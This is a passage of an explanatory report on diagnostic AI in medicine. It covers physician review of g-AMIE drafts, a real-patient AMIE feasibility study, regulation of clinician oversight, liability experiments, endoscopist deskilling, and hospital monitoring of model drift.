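Reviewers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases and asked for a follow-up in four. In 55% of cases, they saw no clinically important reason to change the message, but they thought half of the plans needed an important change. Common edits added tests or more urgent care, removed invented details and shortened the text.

Some of the errors were consequential, as when g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and then described gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Errors of this kind were about as common in g-AMIE's notes (12.5%) as in those by physicians (21%) and NPs and PAs (14.3%). Reviewers consistently corrected them in the cases the researchers examined closely.

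Yet the independent raters judged that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four cases and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the NPs' and PAs'. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression to the mean, since a very good draft has more room to get worse. The reviewers also had no training in the task and may have been editing for purposes the raters did not consider, such as billing. Edits improved the follow-up recommendations but generally made the choice of tests worse.

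Although the approval rate was 93%, the raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In another 43% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in 7% they thought there was too little information to send one. Approval makes the physician accountable for the advice, but in this study it did not reliably improve the diagnosis.

### Time per case

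Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation did in an earlier AMIE study. That figure excludes follow-up consultations. If 7% of patients need one, and it takes as long as a full consultation, the average time per patient rises from 60% to about 67% of a full consultation, so a physician could handle three patients in the time two would otherwise take.

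The time saved compared with an ordinary visit could be smaller, because talking is usually faster than typing. The comparison also draws on two separate studies, which had different physicians and cases.

Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's drafts than on the human ones, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews after the study, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, often because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. Shorter notes might save time but could leave out a detail the reviewer needs.

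### What the reviewer cannot see

Because the screen includes the transcript, a careful reviewer can catch a note that misstates what the patient typed. Questions that g-AMIE never asked are harder to notice. Each scenario had ten warning signs to ask about, and g-AMIE missed between three and four of them on average. The note shows "N/A" if the interview did not cover a standard item such as allergies, but it has no such marker for a missing question about a symptom such as pain on breathing in. The reviewer also reads the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, which risks the anchoring described earlier.

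Vedadi and colleagues answer that a good clinician would not ask about all ten signs, and that nobody has established how many are enough for a safe consultation. The human groups asked about fewer. The raters, who knew the correct answers, found too little information in only four g-AMIE cases, which is also reassuring. A more direct test would be to delete the exchange about a decisive symptom from some transcripts, rewrite the notes to match, and count how often reviewers ask for a follow-up.

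Patient actors also make the reviewer's job easier because each scenario has a known answer and the actor's script includes any measurements the patient could report. An actor's condition also cannot worsen while a draft waits for review, so the study could not measure the harm of a delay. The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios do not represent a real clinic.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

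In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw their clinician. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

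In this trial, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, as topics to discuss at their appointment, without a physician approving them first, so the trial did not test g-AMIE's design. A physician watched every chat live through a video call with screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient asked to stop, the AI caused serious distress, there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, or the conversation could lead to clinical harm. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

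Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true rate of stopped chats of up to about 3.6%. They clarified or corrected something in three chats. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. Two of the three remarks in the original paper concerned possible emergencies, where a physician reviewing the chat later might have been too late to help.

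The supervision added to physicians' work. One physician had to attend each chat from start to finish, sometimes after helping the patient log in and share the screen. A different clinician then held the usual appointment. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had long medication lists. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource-intensive but do not report how many minutes it took. They defend it as a way to establish safety before trying lighter supervision.

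The clinicians were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read them. Staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which caused delays. In the 44 responses about chats that clinicians could review, 75% said the material helped them prepare and 57% said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Some clinicians disliked reviewing the same patient twice, once when the email came and again before the visit. A clinic that used g-AMIE would have to set aside time for reviews, because patients would get no advice until someone had done them.

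AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). Its first choice was right in 55 (56%), well below g-AMIE's 82% with actors, although the AI versions and the methods of judging differed. The true accuracy may be lower, because in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which usually rested on the opinion of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list beforehand.

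AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose as the chats went on but was unrelated to whether they were correct, so a clinic could not use it to decide which drafts need a closer review. UC San Diego does use its sepsis scores this way.

Raters who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the medical record and AMIE's summary.

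The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two patients still had to leave during the chat because their real concern, pregnancy for one and mental health for the other, differed from the one recorded at booking. This problem rarely arises with actors who follow a script. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients and needed a computer, so the chats may have gone more smoothly than they would in routine use.

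Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, is under way. A randomised comparison could show whether AI interviews save physicians time if it counts the minutes spent on reviews, corrections and follow-up consultations.

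## Whether clinicians can be relied on to catch AI errors

The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts could edit them freely, but their edits made its diagnoses worse more often than better. Regulators and most of the designs described so far nevertheless rely on clinicians to catch an AI's errors.

### What the rules ask

The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. Its *Article 14* (European Commission) requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard this awareness would be to enforce. It also objects that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address how design and working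 context cause the bias.

The same article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, a requirement that does not apply to diagnoses.

The oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, and another firm, Freshfields, lists medical devices among the products for which the high-risk rules now start on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. Only one had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

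The duty may not apply to medical devices at all. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The proposal is part of a wider revision of device law, on which the European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

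In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is intended to enable them to "independently review the basis for" its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, repeats this test. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. The test concerns the software's intended purpose, so developers do not have to show that clinicians actually notice its errors.

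In 2018, Japan's health ministry defined AI as a "tool" and left final responsibility for a diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

### The argument against relying on the clinician

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026) argues against relying on clinicians to catch AI errors. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the override proves wrong, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the doctor may be liable.

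When an AI flags a thyroid nodule as malignant but a specialist thinks it looks like a cyst, the flag is probably wrong. *The Performance of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in Interpreting Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound* reports that ultrasound finds nodules in up to 60% of healthy people and that 90% to 95% of nodules are benign. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 nodules are malignant and that the AI has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It would flag 63 cancers and 186 benign nodules, so about three in four flags would be false. The share would be higher among nodules that look like cysts to a specialist. Most thyroid cancers also grow slowly. Overriding the flag may well be the best decision for the patient, even though it is riskier for the doctor than following it.

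One argument against relying on clinicians is that they already work at the limits of their time and attention, and checking every output uses time the AI was supposed to save. Even clinicians with time to check often cannot see how the AI reached its answer, so they have little to judge it by. Rejecting the answer then means extra work and legal exposure. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the rules move responsibility for an AI's safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a dependable safeguard. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly call this kind of oversight symbolic in a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, which HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises.

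The claim about time is only partly right, because checking can be much quicker than doing the work from scratch. GEMINI's senior readers settled most of the AI's flags within 30 seconds, and reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation. These times don't measure whether a quick check finds the errors.

There is better evidence that clinicians lack the information to judge whether the AI is right. In the London screening study, readers overruled correct and false AI flags at nearly the same rate, and dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. AHRQ adds that clinicians may examine an output less closely if it confirms what they already suspect, and that a plausible suggestion can stop them from thinking of less common diseases. Patients may also give a poorer account of their symptoms. Cambridge Judge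 Business School describes an experiment in which people reported symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to an AI instead of a doctor.

### When a check does more harm than good

A reviewer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer spoils. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, review helps only when

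e × c > (1 − e) × w.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 answers and makes 18 wrong. If a better AI is wrong in only 2%, the reviewer corrects 10 and makes about 20 wrong, so patients would do better without the review. For the review to help, the reviewer would have to change no more than about 1% of right answers to wrong ones.

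The example assumes that the reviewer spots the better AI's errors as well as the weaker one's. In practice, the remaining errors may be harder to see, and people watch a reliable machine less closely. But a reviewer who intervenes only to prevent serious harm could still be worth having, because the two kinds of mistake would no longer be equally bad.

### Does responsibility make physicians more careful?

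One defence of the present rules is that clinicians will check more carefully if they know they will have to answer for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an online experiment with 96 physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. Physicians could revise their own diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

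The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. One group read that they were fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A "dynamic" group received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group read no statement about responsibility.

| Responsibility | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
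|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to accuracy (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 9.8 percentage points). This is weak evidence against the defence. Physicians in the control group probably assumed that they were responsible anyway, so the two groups may have differed little. The physicians also saw no real patients and faced no risk of a lawsuit.

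The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the control group (interval 4.3 to 20.7). A prompt at the moment of disagreement is easy to add, and it plausibly works better than a statement physicians read once at the start. However, the dynamic and equal groups changed their answers about equally often after seeing the same model's advice, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. The dynamic group may have been much better at choosing when to change, or the small groups may have differed by chance. It is hard to tell which without knowing how often GPT-5.2 was right. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time.

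Judging from the values, the researchers seem to have compared average confidence with overall accuracy, so the small confidence gap does not show that physicians could tell which cases they got wrong. A physician who felt 70% sure of every case and got seven out of ten right would have no gap, but their confidence would not help identify the three errors.

### Whom people blame for a missed diagnosis

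Researchers have tested the claim about legal risk by asking members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

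When both the clinician and the AI had missed the bleed, telling mock jurors how often the AI's negative results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people tend to think of AI as infallible until they learn its error rate.

People's judgments also depended on how the radiologist had used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the flag already showing, had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

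This gives radiologists a legal reason to read before they see the AI's opinion, as they did in GEMINI. But in both versions of the story, the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The second reading improved only the jurors' opinion of the radiologist, and in a real hospital it would take more of the radiologist's time.

In the scenarios where the radiologist disagreed with the AI, the AI was always right, unlike in real disagreements. GEMINI's senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's flags, and most of those women presumably had no cancer, but a jury would hear only about one who did. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, causing patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. The experiments show how jurors might react but did not measure whether radiologists change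 their decisions as a result.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* examines AI advice on treatment rather than diagnosis. Participants, including German physicians, judged a doctor who had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose, and whose patient came to harm after the treatment. As the title indicates, following the advice can protect a doctor from blame.

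At least one hospital's rules create a similar incentive. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital that combines AI with traditional Chinese medicine, where a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case and divide the liability. A doctor who is unsure therefore has a reason to agree with the AI, because liability is divided if both turn out to be wrong.

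The meta-analysis *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* found that the share of clinicians concerned about accountability for AI misdiagnosis ranged from 12% to 85% across four surveys.

People also blame the hospital. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 600 people, mostly British and American, on how they would react if a patient were harmed. Higher scores mean more responsibility placed on the hospital or a greater likelihood of legal action.

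| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 4.82 | 3.72 |
| Physician combining the AI's input with an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| AI first, then a physician's review | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| AI with limited oversight by a physician | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |

Adding a physician's review after the AI's answer did not significantly reduce blame compared with using AI alone. Participants were more forgiving only when the physician had also assessed the case independently, and even then the drop in likely legal action was not statistically significant. Hospitals may therefore gain little legal protection by asking doctors to approve AI outputs. The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of them works. That could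 reassure the public without making anyone safer, unless hospitals also change how their doctors work.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only while they can still do the task without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish centres had lost some of this ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. The centres introduced this kind of AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it.

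The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the following three months, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

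One explanation is that doctors who get used to the AI's marks search less carefully without them. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so other changes during that time could have lowered detection. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

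The results from examinations with AI are a reason for caution about blaming skill loss. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. A change in the patients or the workload could explain why detection fell both with and without AI. Skill loss could explain it too, but only if it outweighed the AI's help.

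Three months is also a short time for specialists to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. They may instead have paid less attention. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but the remedy differs. Regular sessions without AI might restore attention quickly, whereas lost skill could need retraining. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how both groups perform without it.

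### Owning a decision and detecting an error

Even if clinicians are poor at catching an AI's errors, they may still be needed to take responsibility for decisions. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports a commentary by physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. They argue that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision.

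Their reason is that treatment often has no single correct answer. Patients may differ from the people in clinical trials, have several illnesses or want a different outcome from the one the trial measured. Departing from the standard treatment is often good medicine, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision. Under the threshold rule, AI can supply the probability of disease, but the patient and the doctor must decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

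There are good reasons to keep a clinician in charge of treatment, but they do not show that the clinician can tell when the AI's probability is wrong. Suppose a thyroid AI gives a nodule an 8% chance of being cancer. The doctor and patient discuss a biopsy and decide to wait and repeat the scan, which is reasonable at 8%. But if the clinic has since bought a new ultrasound machine, and a quarter of nodules with that score now turn out to be cancer, the decision is based on the wrong probability. The doctor can take full responsibility for the decision but cannot discover the error from one patient. Someone who compares several hundred scores with biopsy results could find it.

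Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves draft after draft without thinking would not meet the first condition, and one who has lost the skill to reason about the case would be unable to meet it. Their standard is therefore stricter than a rule that only requires a clinician's approval.

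### Checking the system as well as the case

To make clinicians' checks more realistic, the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the longer term, he wants regulators and hospitals to evaluate AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision, particularly where medical staff are scarce. Developers would then have to show that the AI is safe without relying on a clinician to catch its errors.

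Duke Health's *Comment* reports a similar argument from van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say people can oversee an AI only if they know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Article 14 covers most of these conditions but does not mention time, the one a busy clinic is least likely to meet.

Hospitals can also look for errors across many cases at once, starting with a test on local patients before anyone acts on the system's output. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* recommends this for thyroid AI because its performance can change with the vendor and the machine. The silent test of Google's mammography system in London showed that the AI would have recalled more than twice as many women as the human readers. Nong, Adler-Milstein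 and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that only 61% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data.

After a system goes live, the hospital has to watch for drift, a change in performance over time. The easiest thing to track is how often the system flags a scan. If it normally flags 5% of 2,000 scans a week, the weekly count will usually vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so a jump to 130 should prompt an investigation. A drop in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If one scan in 200 shows a cancer, the hospital would need about 85 confirmed cancers, or two months of scans, to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%, and it would also have to wait for any interval cancers to be diagnosed.

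A random audit of cases that the AI called negative, like the one suggested for tuberculosis screening, can find some of the missed cases sooner. If independent reviewers find no disease in 300 such cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of missed disease is below 1%. At ten minutes a case, this would take 50 hours, while spending one minute on each of 20,000 AI results a year would take 333 hours. The audit takes less time overall and gives the reviewer time to think about each case. However, showing that the rate is below 1% is not enough in breast screening, where fewer than 1% of people screened have cancer, so programmes there need cancer registries and much larger samples. An audit also can only protect future patients, because it comes too late for a patient whose urgent illness the AI missed last month.

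Checks on an AI tool help only if someone has the authority to act on a bad result. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began raising spurious alerts. A committee responsible for clinical AI made the decision, so nurses did not have to keep overriding alerts one at a time.

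Many hospitals have not settled who would do this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, found that the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors were poorly specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 that went undiagnosed. The Shenzhen hospital's rules are more explicit on this point. They make the hospital responsible for deployment, staff training and keeping audit logs, and make developers liable if they fail to fix an error after being notified of it.

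Staff must also be able to work without an AI tool when it is switched off. If doctors do find fewer adenomas after getting used to AI, a clinic that turns off a faulty system will for a time offer worse care than it did before it bought one. A hospital can prepare by having staff do some of their work without the AI and recording the results, which would also show whether they are losing the skill.
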